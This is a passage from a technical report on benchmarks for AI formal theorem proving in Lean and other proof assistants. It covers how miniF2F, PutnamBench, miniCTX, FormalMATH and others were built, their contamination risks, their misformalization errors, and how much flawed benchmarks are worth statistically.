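Xin and colleagues tested each model in two settings. In the curated setting, the prompt includes only the items from other files that the known proof needs. In the full setting, it includes the statements from the whole repository, or as many as fit. Each model had eight attempts, and the three general-purpose models could also try to repair each failed attempt up to three times.

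| Model | Curated | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The most striking result is Goedel-Prover-V2's, in the last row. The prover specializes in Lean and has solved 92.6% of *miniF2F*, though with 1,024 attempts per problem. Xin and colleagues did not isolate the cause of its poor result, but they mention unfamiliar definitions, long chains of dependencies and the small number of attempts. The lack of a repair loop may also have hurt it. Failure was more common on theorems with longer chains, but the correlation was moderate, at about 0.36.

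The gap between mathematics and program proofs is probably smaller than these scores suggest because of how the team built the test. They removed theorems that Lean's standard automation can prove, so an ordinary program proof is likely to be easier than those in the test. They also hid the lemmas from earlier in the same file, which anyone working on the project would see. On a subset of 100 theorems, Gemini solved 65% when it could read the statements of those lemmas and 41% in the standard full setting.

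Newer systems have also made some program-proof benchmarks nearly useless for comparing the best provers. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EasyProver, which runs many agents based on Claude Fable 5. EasyProver settled all 189 Verina tasks and 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a collection of proof obligations from industrial software. It proved that nine of those 597 were false. It also solved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, so its success rates on programs and mathematics now hardly differ on these tests.

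Easy tasks may be part of the reason. *P$^{3}$* (2026) points out that Verina and similar Lean benchmarks draw mostly on textbooks and programming contests, and that a typical task covers a single short function. Real software has several functions that share data and must stay consistent with each other. *P$^{3}$* therefore introduces Lean4Commit0, which takes its tasks from 108 real libraries.

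Ganguly and colleagues generated harder tasks instead of extracting them. In their pipeline, AEGIS, AI agents write Rust solutions to programming-contest problems, a program translates these into Lean, and another agent writes theorems about the result. The translation keeps details that a textbook version would leave out, so a proof may have to show that a 32-bit number never overflows, even if this doesn't affect the answer. With 30 minutes per theorem, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled theorems (52.7%). Some of the rest may be false, since a model wrote them and nobody has proved them, so the highest possible score is unknown. AEGIS is more scalable than any library, but it loses the main advantage of extraction, that every theorem comes with a proof.

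### Contamination and time-based splits

A split controls which proofs researchers use to train their own model, but not what a language model was trained on earlier. Developers train language models on large parts of the internet, and the big proof libraries are all online. Yang and colleagues warn that many of their test proofs were on GitHub before GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. *Baldur* gives a similar warning about the Isabelle proofs in PISA.

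Developers who control the training data can remove the overlap, but only roughly. *Llemma* (2023) removed from its training data every Isabelle theorem that shared a name with one in PISA's test set. This deleted more than 10,000 theorems and left 251,000, which seems a reasonable loss. Many of the deleted theorems probably had nothing but a name in common with the test theorems, and a test theorem copied under a new name would have stayed in.

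Another approach is to test only on theorems that are newer than the model. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) contains 762 theorems from Lean projects, half for validation and half for testing. Some were added since March 2024 to Mathlib or to SciLean, a library for scientific computing. Others come from two research projects that had started only months earlier, one on the prime number theorem and one on a combinatorics result known as PFR. The rest come from a textbook and a physics library.

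A theorem added to an old Mathlib file after a model was trained tests whether the model can prove something it has not seen, but the definitions and neighboring lemmas may be familiar. If the whole project did not exist during training, the theorem also tests whether the model can work with new definitions. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish between new theorems, new surroundings and entirely new projects.

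Each item in miniCTX includes the part of the file that comes before the theorem, with comments and earlier proofs. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to read this context, and it solved 35.9% of the test theorems, compared with 19.5% for a version that saw only the proof state. On miniF2F, whose problems have no context, the two scored 33.6% and 32.8%. GPT-4o improved from 11.7% to 27.1% on miniCTX when its prompt included the context. On one file, its success rate was 22% with the definitions and the statements of earlier lemmas, and 34% when it could also read their proofs. Datasets that reduce a theorem to its proof states and premises therefore omit information that provers can use.

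Scores also differed widely between projects. The small model solved 61% of the physics theorems, whose human proofs average about three lines, but only 6% of the main PFR set, whose proofs average 27 lines. A different mix of projects would have produced a very different average score, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the mix that Hu and colleagues chose.

A time-based split only works for models trained before its cutoff. For the Mathlib theorems, that cutoff is April 2024, and all the leading models were trained later. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, tested 14 models on 50 theorems from miniCTX. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, proving 86% after up to 32 rounds of correction. Some of this is surely real progress, but the proofs had been public for about two years, so the result no longer shows that a model can handle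 new material. As in VeriSoftBench, models specialized for Lean did much worse than general models, perhaps because they had been trained too narrowly on problems without context.

Hu and colleagues anticipated the problem and released a tool that automatically extracts theorems from new projects to update the benchmark. miniCTX can therefore keep growing as long as people keep writing Lean. However, scores from different editions are not comparable unless someone reruns the older models.

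In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) select mathematics that nobody has published in Lean, instead of relying on dates. Their 771 validation items come from a logic textbook and the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. A system receives a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and must write both in Lean, with no Lean version online to copy. This protection also ends once someone publishes the Lean proofs. The approach also loses some faithfulness, because each item is now a translation.

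## miniF2F and PutnamBench: competition problems translated by hand

miniF2F and PutnamBench, probably the two best-known formal benchmarks, consist entirely of translations. Their builders took problems from competitions and courses and wrote each one out in a formal language. Any item could therefore be a misformalization, and every new item takes human time. In return, the builders could choose problems whose difficulty for humans is well known, and could state the same problem in several proof assistants.

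*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) introduced the older benchmark. It has 488 problems, half for testing and half for validation. Only 20 of the 244 test problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Another 60 come from American high-school contests, and 130 come from MATH, a collection of informal problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The builders added the other 34 themselves. One of the easiest problems is to prove that 1·3³ + 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 = 53.

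*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is harder than miniF2F. It contains 640 problems from the Putnam competition, an annual exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada on which the median score is typically zero out of 120. The benchmark includes Lean 4 and Isabelle versions of all 640 problems and Coq versions of 412. The Lean set has since grown to 672 problems, according to UT Austin's PutnamBench website.

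Neither benchmark is scalable in this report's sense. A miniF2F statement took about 15 minutes to write and half that to review. A PutnamBench statement took about 25 minutes, plus 10 for a second person to check it, so the 1,692 statements of the first release must have taken roughly 1,000 hours.

### One problem in several languages

Problem 11 of the AMC 12, a high-school contest, in 2000 gives two non-zero real numbers a and b with ab = a − b. It asks which of five listed numbers is a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab. The answer is 2. In Lean, the miniF2F statement is:

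```lean
theorem amc12_2000_p11 (a b : ℝ) (h₀ : a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0)
  (h₁ : a * b = a - b) : a / b + b / a - a * b = 2
```

The Isabelle version has almost the same structure:

```
theorem amc12_2000_p11:
  fixes a b::real
  assumes "a ≠ 0" "b ≠ 0" and "a * b = a - b"
  shows "a / b + b / a - a * b = 2"
```

Metamath looks quite different. Without its labels, the statement is:

```
$e |- ( ph -> A e. RR ) $.
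$e |- ( ph -> B e. RR ) $.
$e |- ( ph -> A =/= 0 ) $.
$e |- ( ph -> B =/= 0 ) $.
$e |- ( ph -> ( A x. B ) = ( A - B ) ) $.
$p |- ( ph -> ( ( ( A / B ) + ( B / A ) ) - ( A x. B ) ) = 2 )
```

Lines with `$e` are hypotheses, and the line with `$p` is the theorem to prove. Lean and Isabelle declare a and b as real numbers at the start. Metamath has no types, so "A is a real number" is written as a hypothesis. The symbol `ph` stands for whatever background assumptions the theorem is used under.

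Unlike the English problem, all three versions supply the answer and replace "a possible value" with "always the value". The second change is slight, but it means the formal theorem would be true even if no such a and b existed, whereas the English question requires at least one pair, such as a = 1 and b = 1/2.

Systems differ more when a problem involves objects other than numbers. Putnam 2006 B2 concerns a set X of n real numbers, where n is at least 1. It says that some non-empty subset of X has a sum within 1/(n + 1) of an integer. PutnamBench expresses "a set of n real numbers" in three ways:

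| System | Type of X | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | `Finset ℝ` | `X.card = n` |
| Isabelle | `real set` | `finite X ∧ card X = n` |
| Coq | `seq R` | `uniq X /\ size X = n` |

The Lean version uses a type for finite sets, the Isabelle version assumes that an arbitrary set is finite, and the Coq version uses a list without repetitions. The Coq version also spells out where whole numbers become real numbers, while Lean and Isabelle infer this. If Lean treated 1/(n + 1) as a division of whole numbers, it would round the result down to 0, and the theorem would be false for the set containing only 1/2.

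### Comparing proof assistants

Stating the same problems in several languages was meant to make proof assistants comparable. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a test set drawn from one library cannot be used for this comparison, because many of its lemmas exist only to make that library work. They trained GPT-f models on Lean and on Metamath with comparable computing budgets, and gave each model eight attempts per test problem. The Lean model solved 29.2% of the problems and the Metamath model solved 1.6%.

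They attribute most of the gap to Lean's powerful tactics. One problem is to prove that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2. The model's Lean proof is a single call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with the hint that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The tactic fails without this hint. In Metamath, which has no tactics, the model found no proof.

This finding about automation is useful, but similar comparisons have become rare because most work has moved to Lean. PutnamBench has gained 32 problems in Lean since its release and none in Isabelle or Coq, and the main revision of miniF2F covers only Lean. The trend probably reinforces itself, because a team that reported results in Isabelle today would have few recent scores to compare them with.

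Coq presents an additional difficulty because, according to Jason Rute, it offers many ways to express the same thing. He thought this had held up a Coq version of miniF2F. Rute was replying to Tsoukalas (2024), who announced PutnamBench to Lean users in a chat thread of the same name. Its Coq statements rely on several different libraries.

### Questions that ask for an answer

Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. A formal theorem has to be a statement that is true or false, so the translator must rephrase a problem that begins "Find all functions such that…". In miniF2F, the statement includes the answer, and the system only has to prove it correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes much easier than solving the original problem.

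Giving the answer in the formal statement makes comparisons with informal tests misleading. The miniF2F paper reports that GPT-f solved 51.4% of the benchmark's problems taken from MATH's algebra category, whereas GPT-3, a larger model, had scored 6.0% on that category in ordinary language. Lean's automation explains part of the difference, but GPT-f was also given the answers, which GPT-3 had to find.

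PutnamBench separates the answer from the theorem. Putnam 2020 A3 defines a sequence by a₀ = π/2 and aₙ = sin(aₙ₋₁), and asks whether the sum of the squares aₙ² converges. It does not, so the answer is "False":

```lean
abbrev putnam_2020_a3_solution : Prop := False

theorem putnam_2020_a3 (a : ℕ → ℝ) (ha0 : a 0 = Real.pi / 2)
  (ha : ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 1 → a n = Real.sin (a (n - 1))) :
  (∃ L : ℝ, Tendsto (fun m : ℕ => ∑ n : Icc 1 m, (a n)^2) atTop (𝓝 L))
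    ↔ putnam_2020_a3_solution
```

A tester can keep the first line, which makes the task easier, or blank out `False` and require the system to supply it.

The harder task has a loophole, which Adam Topaz described in the chat thread within an hour of the announcement. A system could fill the blank with the question itself. The theorem would then be that the sum converges if and only if the sum converges, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Topaz showed that the same trick would appear to settle the Riemann hypothesis. For yes-or-no questions, a checker can require the blank to contain literally `True` or `False`. What counts as an answer is harder to define for "find all" questions, and Tsoukalas replied that the team had not tried to define it. In their own experiments, they filled in the correct answers and tested only the proofs.

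### From one solved problem to 672

The best of the first scores on miniF2F was 29.2%, in 2021. By July 2025, *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. Wizwand's *automated theorem proving*, a website that collects results, lists Seed-Prover at 99.6%, or all but one of the 244 test problems.

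Scores on PutnamBench stayed low for longer than those on miniF2F, then rose faster. At release, GPT-4o solved one of the 640 Lean problems, with ten attempts per problem. In March 2025 the best system solved 8 of 657, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. Four months later Seed-Prover solved just over half. By the end of 2025 a system called Hilbert had solved 70% and Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 87.9%, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*.

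Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 25, 2026. EasyProver, described in the previous section, has solved 669. Their PutnamBench scores are therefore weak evidence of which system is better at mathematics.

The benchmark can still measure cost. Aleph's proofs cost $73.98 on average, with a range of $0.09 to $1,468.74. The company also published figures in November 2025, December 2025 and January 2026, which the last column uses to estimate the cost of each newly solved problem. These estimates are rough and assume the company counted costs the same way each time.

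| Report | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem | Implied cost per newly solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 500 | $23 | $23 |
| December 2025 | 637 | $54 | about $170 |
| January 2026 | 668 | $68 | about $360 |
| August 2026 | 672 | $74 | about $1,100 |

The last few problems cost nearly 50 times as much as a typical early one. Two systems that solve every problem could have very different cost curves, and a user would want to know which is cheaper.

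Saturation also depends on the budget. In 2026, Klingner and colleagues tested general-purpose and specialized models on 50 miniF2F problems. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 92% with up to 32 rounds of correction. Two open models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS 120B, had competitive success rates at less than a cent per correct proof. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but miniF2F can evidently still distinguish between cheap models.

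Errors are also easier to find in a nearly solved benchmark, because few unsolved items remain and each is worth investigating. Aleph had access to the English problems and proposed corrections to 28 formal statements that did not match them. The company's staff checked the corrections, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28. This was two years after release, and other Lean users had been reporting errors from the start. About 20 minutes after the announcement, one of them noticed that an example printed in the paper supplied a key definition only as a default value. Lean allows any other value to replace a default, so the theorem was probably not the intended one.

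### The review of miniF2F

miniF2F was four years old when Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 Lean statements with the English problems. They changed more than 300. Sixteen had been unprovable, 13 of them in the test set. One failure in 244 gives 99.6%, so Seed-Prover's score cannot come from a version that still contained all 13.

One unprovable item states that if the cube root of a real number r and the reciprocal of that root add up to 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The translator wrote the cube root with Mathlib's power function, the obvious choice, but its more general definition makes (−8)^(1/3) equal to 1 rather than the −2 a high-school student would expect. Under that definition, some negative values of r also satisfy the assumption, and r³ + 1/r³ is then negative.

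Many more statements were too easy. In one problem, the infinite nested root √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9, and the solver must find x, which is 72. The Lean version required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), which is one step short of finding x.

Ospanov and colleagues produced two revised versions of miniF2F. In the simplified version, miniF2F-v2s, the English and Lean statements match, but both may include the answer. The competition version, miniF2F-v2c, restores the original difficulty by listing the options of multiple-choice questions and leaving the answer blank where contestants had to find it. The table gives test scores with 32 attempts per problem.

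| Prover | Original | Simplified (v2s) | Competition (v2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every score fell, even though the repairs had made 13 impossible test problems solvable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 13 fewer problems on v2s. It gained five of the formerly impossible problems but lost 17 that had been too easy, so errors that made problems easier had raised its score more than errors that made them impossible had lowered it. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 19 fewer problems, but these two groups account for a net loss of only two. The rest may be due to smaller edits or to chance.

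The order of the five provers is the same in all three columns, so the faulty version still ranked them correctly. It was less reliable for measuring how good each prover was or how large the gaps between them were.

The errors matter more for systems that translate the English problem themselves and then prove their translation. Ospanov and colleagues combined a translation model with Goedel-Prover-V2 and gave no credit for proofs of heavily simplified problems. The combined system scored 49.2% on the original test set and 69.7% on v2s, where the English statements were clearer and more accurate.

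Correcting a benchmark means that old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. Eric Wieser, one of the Lean users who helped repair PutnamBench, argued in the chat thread that builders should correct mistakes anyway. Updating Lean or Mathlib can also change how hard a problem is, and a benchmark frozen on an old version would reward systems that are less useful to people working with the current one. This seems right, provided every published score names the version. The 2026 audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, for instance, counts errors separately for different versions of miniF2F.

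### What competition problems represent

PutnamBench is close to complete for the small class of Putnam exam problems. Each exam has 12 problems, so the exams from 1962 to 2023 contain roughly 740, and the first release covered 640 of them. But the omissions are systematic. Tsoukalas and colleagues could include few problems in geometry and probability because the libraries lacked the necessary definitions. In their overlapping categories, they count 253 problems in algebra, 226 in analysis, 68 in geometry and only 9 in probability. miniF2F is also heavily weighted toward algebra and number theory, because Zheng and colleagues wanted problems that most proof assistants could express.

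Some of the geometry problems that were included had errors in their formal statements. Putnam 2013 A5 is about areas of triangles in three-dimensional space. The first Lean version used volume instead of area, so every triangle's area was zero. In March 2025 Joseph Myers, another Lean user, pointed out that the version then in use still did not measure area in the usual sense. It took the distance between two points to be the largest difference in any one coordinate.

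Even if every Putnam problem were translated perfectly, the benchmark would cover an unusual kind of mathematics. The problems are short and self-contained, and their setters know that each has a fairly neat solution that a student could find in a few hours. A researcher rarely knows whether a conjecture is true, let alone whether it has a short proof. Competition problems also need few new definitions, while much of research is choosing the right ones. Formal proofs of these problems can still be long. Aleph's averaged 924 lines, and the longest had 7,598.

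People already understand what it means to solve a competition problem, so a score of 8 out of 12 on a Putnam exam is easier to interpret than a 51% success rate on lemmas sampled at random from Mathlib. Comparing such scores with human results is fair only if the formal problems are as hard as the originals, and in miniF2F they often were not.

### Disguised names, new problems and private tests

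Solutions to old competition problems are widely available online. Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that direct contamination was nevertheless unlikely, because nobody seemed to have written formal proofs of them. They published no proofs, whereas the builders of miniF2F invited users to contribute proofs to the benchmark. Withholding formal proofs helps keep them out of training data, but a model can still learn the idea behind a proof, often the hard part, from an informal solution. A theorem name such as `putnam_1988_b1` can also help the model recall that solution.

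Changing the names is one way to test how much a model depends on such clues. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did this with 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced the names of definitions, operations and theorems, such as "add", with increasingly random strings but kept the logic the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved significantly fewer of the renamed problems. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 and the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant drop, but all five models took longer.

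This suggests that the stronger models did not simply recall proofs by name. It does not rule out contamination, because a model could still recognize the structure of ordinary arithmetic, though Li saw no sign of this in the answers. A lower score does not prove memorization either, since humans would also find it harder to prove theorems about an operation called "xq7f".

New problems make a better test because they are less likely to be in a system's training data. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's system solved 8 of that year's 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition, and the other 4 within days. As with miniCTX, this protection against contamination is temporary, and the Putnam exam supplies only 12 new problems a year.

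Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead keep most of their benchmark, *FormalProofBench*, unpublished. Its 200 problems come from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams. Six experienced Lean users wrote the statements, and at least one other person reviewed each. A model receives the problem in English and Lean and has up to 40 turns in which to search Mathlib, run code and submit a proof. The best of the late-2025 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%. The scores are low partly because the team looked for problems that would challenge the models of the time.

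Keeping the problems private makes it much less likely that a model has trained on the Lean statements. This protection is incomplete because the English originals are in textbooks and every test sends the Lean statements to the company that runs the model.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot look for errors. Lean users found mistakes in PutnamBench within minutes, and others turned up over two years. Only FormalProofBench's own reviewers can check its problems, and a sample in the paper suggests that they miss some errors. The English exercise is about a nonnegative function, but the Lean statement as printed omits this condition. The theorem is still true without it, though slightly harder to prove. If the omission had made the theorem false, users of the benchmark would have seen only that no model solved one of the 200 problems.

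Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests, because the public leaderboard of Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, uses a private set of 100 problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its scores from that leaderboard.

Lean's own leaderboard, lean-eval, takes the opposite approach. Anyone can propose a problem, and reviewers decide whether to add it to a future release. Everyone can inspect the statements, but contamination becomes more likely as each release ages. The leaderboard therefore depends on a steady supply of new problems and reviewers.

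## FormalMATH: thousands of statements translated by machine

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a Lean benchmark of 5,560 problems. Language models translated the statements, a process called autoformalization, so people only had to check the results. Translating that many problems by hand would take more than 3,200 hours at PutnamBench's pace of about 35 minutes per statement, including a second person's check.

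### From 25,600 problems to 5,560 statements

The problems came from seven collections, four of high-school olympiad problems and three of undergraduate exercises. Yu and colleagues first had a general model such as GPT-4 translate problems into Lean. They kept 9,260 translations that compiled and used them to train smaller translation models. These models wrote several candidate statements for each problem, which then had to pass four filters:

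1. Lean has to accept the statement as well-formed.
2. Five language models each translate the statement back into English, compare it with the original problem and answer "true" or "false". All five have to answer "true".
3. An automatic prover tries to prove the statement's negation. If it succeeds, the statement is false and drops out.
4. One of 12 reviewers, all at the level of IMO medalists, compares the statement with the problem.

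| Filter passed | Share of source problems left | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles in Lean | 92.4% | 23,600 |
| All model judges agree | 32.7% | 8,400 |
| Negation not proved | 30.1% | 7,700 |
| Human review | 21.7% | 5,560 |

The human reviewers rejected 28% of the statements that had passed every automatic filter. Five judges had approved each of those statements, so such a high rate probably means that language models tend to miss the same errors.

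The review took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement. Without the second and third filters, the reviewers would have had to read about 23,600 statements instead of 7,700. If each check took ten minutes, as for PutnamBench, 7,700 checks would take about 1,300 hours, or 40% of the time needed to translate the final set by hand. This is a real saving, but the human work still grows in proportion to the size of the benchmark, so the method is only partly scalable. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) also largely automated the translation of 430 problems from a graduate algebra textbook, but checking the results remained the most laborious part.

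### One problem and the errors that each filter can catch

One of the olympiad problems is to find all pairs of positive integers x and y such that x²y + x + y is divisible by xy² + y + 7. The solutions are (11, 1), (49, 1) and every pair of the form (7t², 7t). The text given to the translator ends with "Prove that the answer is" and these solutions, so, as in miniF2F, the prover does not have to find the answer.

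The Lean version is about natural numbers x and y that are both greater than 0. It expresses divisibility as a remainder and lists the three kinds of solution. It passed all four filters, but slightly different versions would have failed at different points:

- A version with a missing bracket would not compile.
- A version without the condition that x and y are greater than 0 would compile but be false. If x = 7 and y = 0, both expressions equal 7, so one divides the other, but (7, 0) is not on the list. A prover could easily find this counterexample and prove the negation.
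- A version that says only that every solution is on the list, and not that the listed pairs are solutions, would be true but incomplete. Nobody can prove its negation, so the judges or the reviewers would have to notice the omission.

The negation filter removes few statements, because it catches only false statements that the prover can refute. For example, it removed a statement that listed 6, 9 and 15 as the only numbers with a certain property, because the prover showed that 7 has it too.

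Most translation errors (83%) involved a condition that was missing, wrong or unnecessary. One faulty translation contains two errors. The problem is to write 1/2015 as a/5 + b/13 + c/31, where a, b and c are integers, a is from 0 to 4 and b is from 0 to 12, and to find a + b, which is 14. The model added the condition that c is from 0 to 30, which Yu and colleagues point out as an error. The correct value of c is −41, so the extra condition seems to contradict the equation, which would make the theorem trivial to prove. But because a, b and c are integers, Lean rounds every fraction in the equation down to 0. The equation then holds for a = b = c = 0, where a + b is 0, so the theorem is false and would still be false without the condition on c.

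Human review also misses some errors. Yu and colleagues print an example from the finished benchmark in which the task is to find a formula that approximates an integral I(x) accurately as x grows. The answer is √(65π/x)/10. The Lean version requires only that the difference between the integral and the formula approach zero. Both approach zero, so the theorem would still be true if the formula were 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later found other defects in FormalMATH.

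### Which problems survive the filters

The filters also change what the benchmark represents, because some kinds of problem are much more likely to survive than others.

| Source | Level | Problems | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-Math | high school | 934 | 371 | 40% |
| BlueMO | high school | 3,024 | 1,099 | 36% |
| U-Math | undergraduate | 1,100 | 358 | 33% |
| Omni-MATH | high school | 4,430 | 1,210 | 27% |
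| Numina-Olympiad | high school | 11,800 | 2,409 | 20% |
| HARDMath | undergraduate | 1,466 | 67 | 5% |
| DEMIMATH | undergraduate | 2,830 | 46 | 2% |

Undergraduate problems make up 21% of the sources but 8.5% of the benchmark. A prover that solves 50% of the high-school problems and 30% of the undergraduate ones would score about 48% on FormalMATH and 46% on the source problems, even if every Lean statement were perfect.

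FormalMATH covers more topics than miniF2F, including geometry, discrete mathematics, calculus and linear algebra. This mix of topics affects provers' scores. In 2025, Goedel-Prover solved 17% of the high-school algebra problems, 5% of those in calculus and none in discrete mathematics. The best prover that Yu and colleagues tested, Kimina-Prover, solved 16.5% of the full set with 32 attempts per problem. It could solve about 80% of miniF2F at the time.

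Yu and colleagues also made a smaller version, FormalMATH-Lite, for tests with many attempts per problem. Its 425 problems have roughly the same mix of topics as the full set, but they chose similar numbers of problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL could and could not solve. That prover scores 48% on the small version and 10% on the full one, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

### Lean Workbook and NuminaMath-LEAN

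*Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) translated about 57,000 problems from a math contest forum, mainly to produce training data. Its filters are similar to FormalMATH's first two. Each statement has to compile, and one language model translates it back into English so that another can compare it with the original. People checked only samples of the statements.

Ying (2024) announced *Lean Workbook* in a chat thread for Lean users and also released a second set of 83,000 items. Bolton Bailey, a reader of the thread, picked ten items at random and judged that six to eight were correct, depending on strictness. One translation left out the conditions on its variables, and another covered only half of the problem. A third had 5/2 · (ab + bc + ca) instead of 5/(2(ab + bc + ca)). Ten items are too few for a precise estimate. If seven are correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere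 from 40% to 90%.

Another user found an item with an assumption, xyz = 1, that the English problem lacks. Ying's team had used a language model to extract the problems from forum posts, so the mistake could have come from the extraction or from the translation. The dataset did not link to the posts. The assumption was harmless in this case. As Kevin Buzzard pointed out, scaling x, y and z by the same number does not affect whether the inequality holds, so one can always make their product 1.

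NuminaMath-LEAN, released in July 2025, has about 100,000 statements and 35,000 proofs. Bailey (2025), in *Discussion of NuminaMath-LEAN*, confirmed that about 2,000 of the human-written proofs were incomplete and corrected the announcement. Nearly all entries lack the name of the competition they came from, so they are harder to compare with the originals. The dataset used a version of Mathlib that was already about half a year old, but Bailey found that most of the proofs picked at random still compiled in a current version.

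Other teams have tried to improve the filters. *FMC* (2025) returns a failed translation to the translator with an explanation of the error instead of discarding it. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) requires the translator itself to check that every version it writes compiles and preserves the original meaning. These methods can save difficult problems that a single attempt would lose, but they also give wrong translations more chances to pass.

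The same risk arises when a model makes many translations and keeps any that passes, because a filter that works well for one attempt can be much too weak for a hundred. *Herald* (2024), which borrows Lean Workbook's filters to evaluate a translation model, makes 128 attempts per problem and counts a success if one of them passes. Suppose that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations and that the model gets all 128 translations of a problem wrong. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one translation passes would be 99.9%. Real errors are correlated, so the risk is lower.

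Size can also be misleading when datasets contain the same entries. According to *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026), 15–20% of the 1.13 million entries in one combined collection duplicate items in NuminaMath and Lean Workbook.

### CAM-Bench: recovering what the textbook assumes

Competition problems are mostly self-contained, but textbook exercises often rely on definitions and assumptions from earlier in the chapter, so an accurate translation of the exercise alone can be false. *CAM-Bench* addresses this problem for exercises in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis.

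The claim in one exercise is that a large matrix is invertible if and only if a smaller matrix A has full row rank. The large matrix also contains two diagonal matrices, X and S, whose diagonal entries are positive throughout the chapter, but the exercise doesn't repeat this condition. Without it the claim is false, because if X and S are both zero, the large matrix is not invertible for any A.

CAM-Bench's pipeline looks up every theorem, formula or algorithm that an exercise mentions, then everything that those mention, up to a fixed depth. A language model uses this material to rewrite the exercise as a self-contained theorem in English. The model may add an assumption only if the source supports it or the statement needs it to make sense. A language model reviewer then compares the theorem with the original exercise.

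Of 1,550 exercises, 410 (26.5%) passed the first review without repairs. Many of the others lacked a definition or theorem that the pipeline had not recovered, or required a computation or explanation instead of a proof. Repairs brought the total to 841 (54.3%). After translation into Lean and another review, 778 exercises remained, which the builders split into 1,000 theorems.

Recovering context makes textbook exercises usable, but checking that a translation keeps the original meaning remains a problem. One exercise states that six points on a line don't determine a quadratic function uniquely. In the first Lean version, a missing pair of brackets meant that the points did not have to lie on a line. The reviewer noticed this and accepted the corrected version. But the corrected statement, as printed in the paper, doesn't require the functions to be quadratic. It states only that two different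 functions agree at the six points, which is trivially true for any six points.

The reviewer classified 92.5% of the Lean statements as usable. It is hard to know how much to trust this figure, because FormalMATH's experts rejected 28% of the statements that five model judges had approved.

With that caveat, CAM-Bench was difficult for the models tested in 2026. The best conventional result was 19.7% of exercises solved, with 32 attempts at each. GPT-5.4 improved from 11.7% to 44.0% when it could search Mathlib and respond to Lean's error messages over many rounds. M2F, a specialized system, solved 71.5% of a sample of 200 exercises, with a limit of eight hours for each.

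### How much a large but flawed benchmark is worth

G-Research's *Lean 4 Datasets* notes that machine-translated training sets usually have at least 100,000 items, while test sets have 50 to 500. FormalMATH is a test set of 5,560 problems, more than ten times the usual maximum, so it can measure a system's success rate more precisely. If a system can solve half of a large population of problems, its score on a random sample of n problems has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for n = 100 and 0.7 for n = 5,560.

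Defects cause a different kind of error, which does not shrink as the benchmark grows. Suppose 5% of the items are unprovable, and the system solves half of the rest and would have solved half of the defective ones if they had been stated correctly. Its expected score falls from 50% to 47.5%, whether the benchmark has a thousand items or a million.

To combine the two errors, let p be the true pass rate, d the share of unprovable items and q = (1 − d)p the expected score. The typical (root-mean-square) error is

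$$\sqrt{(dp)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For p = 50% and n = 5,560, this gives:

| Unprovable items | Drop in score | Typical error | Size of an equally accurate clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7 points | 5,560 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | about 3,600 |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 2.6 points | about 370 |
| 20% | 10 points | 10.0 points | about 25 |

With 5% of the problems unprovable, the full set of 5,560 is about as informative as 370 error-free problems. Adding more problems of the same quality could never make it as informative as more than 400. For measuring a pass rate, it would be better to translate 400 problems very carefully.

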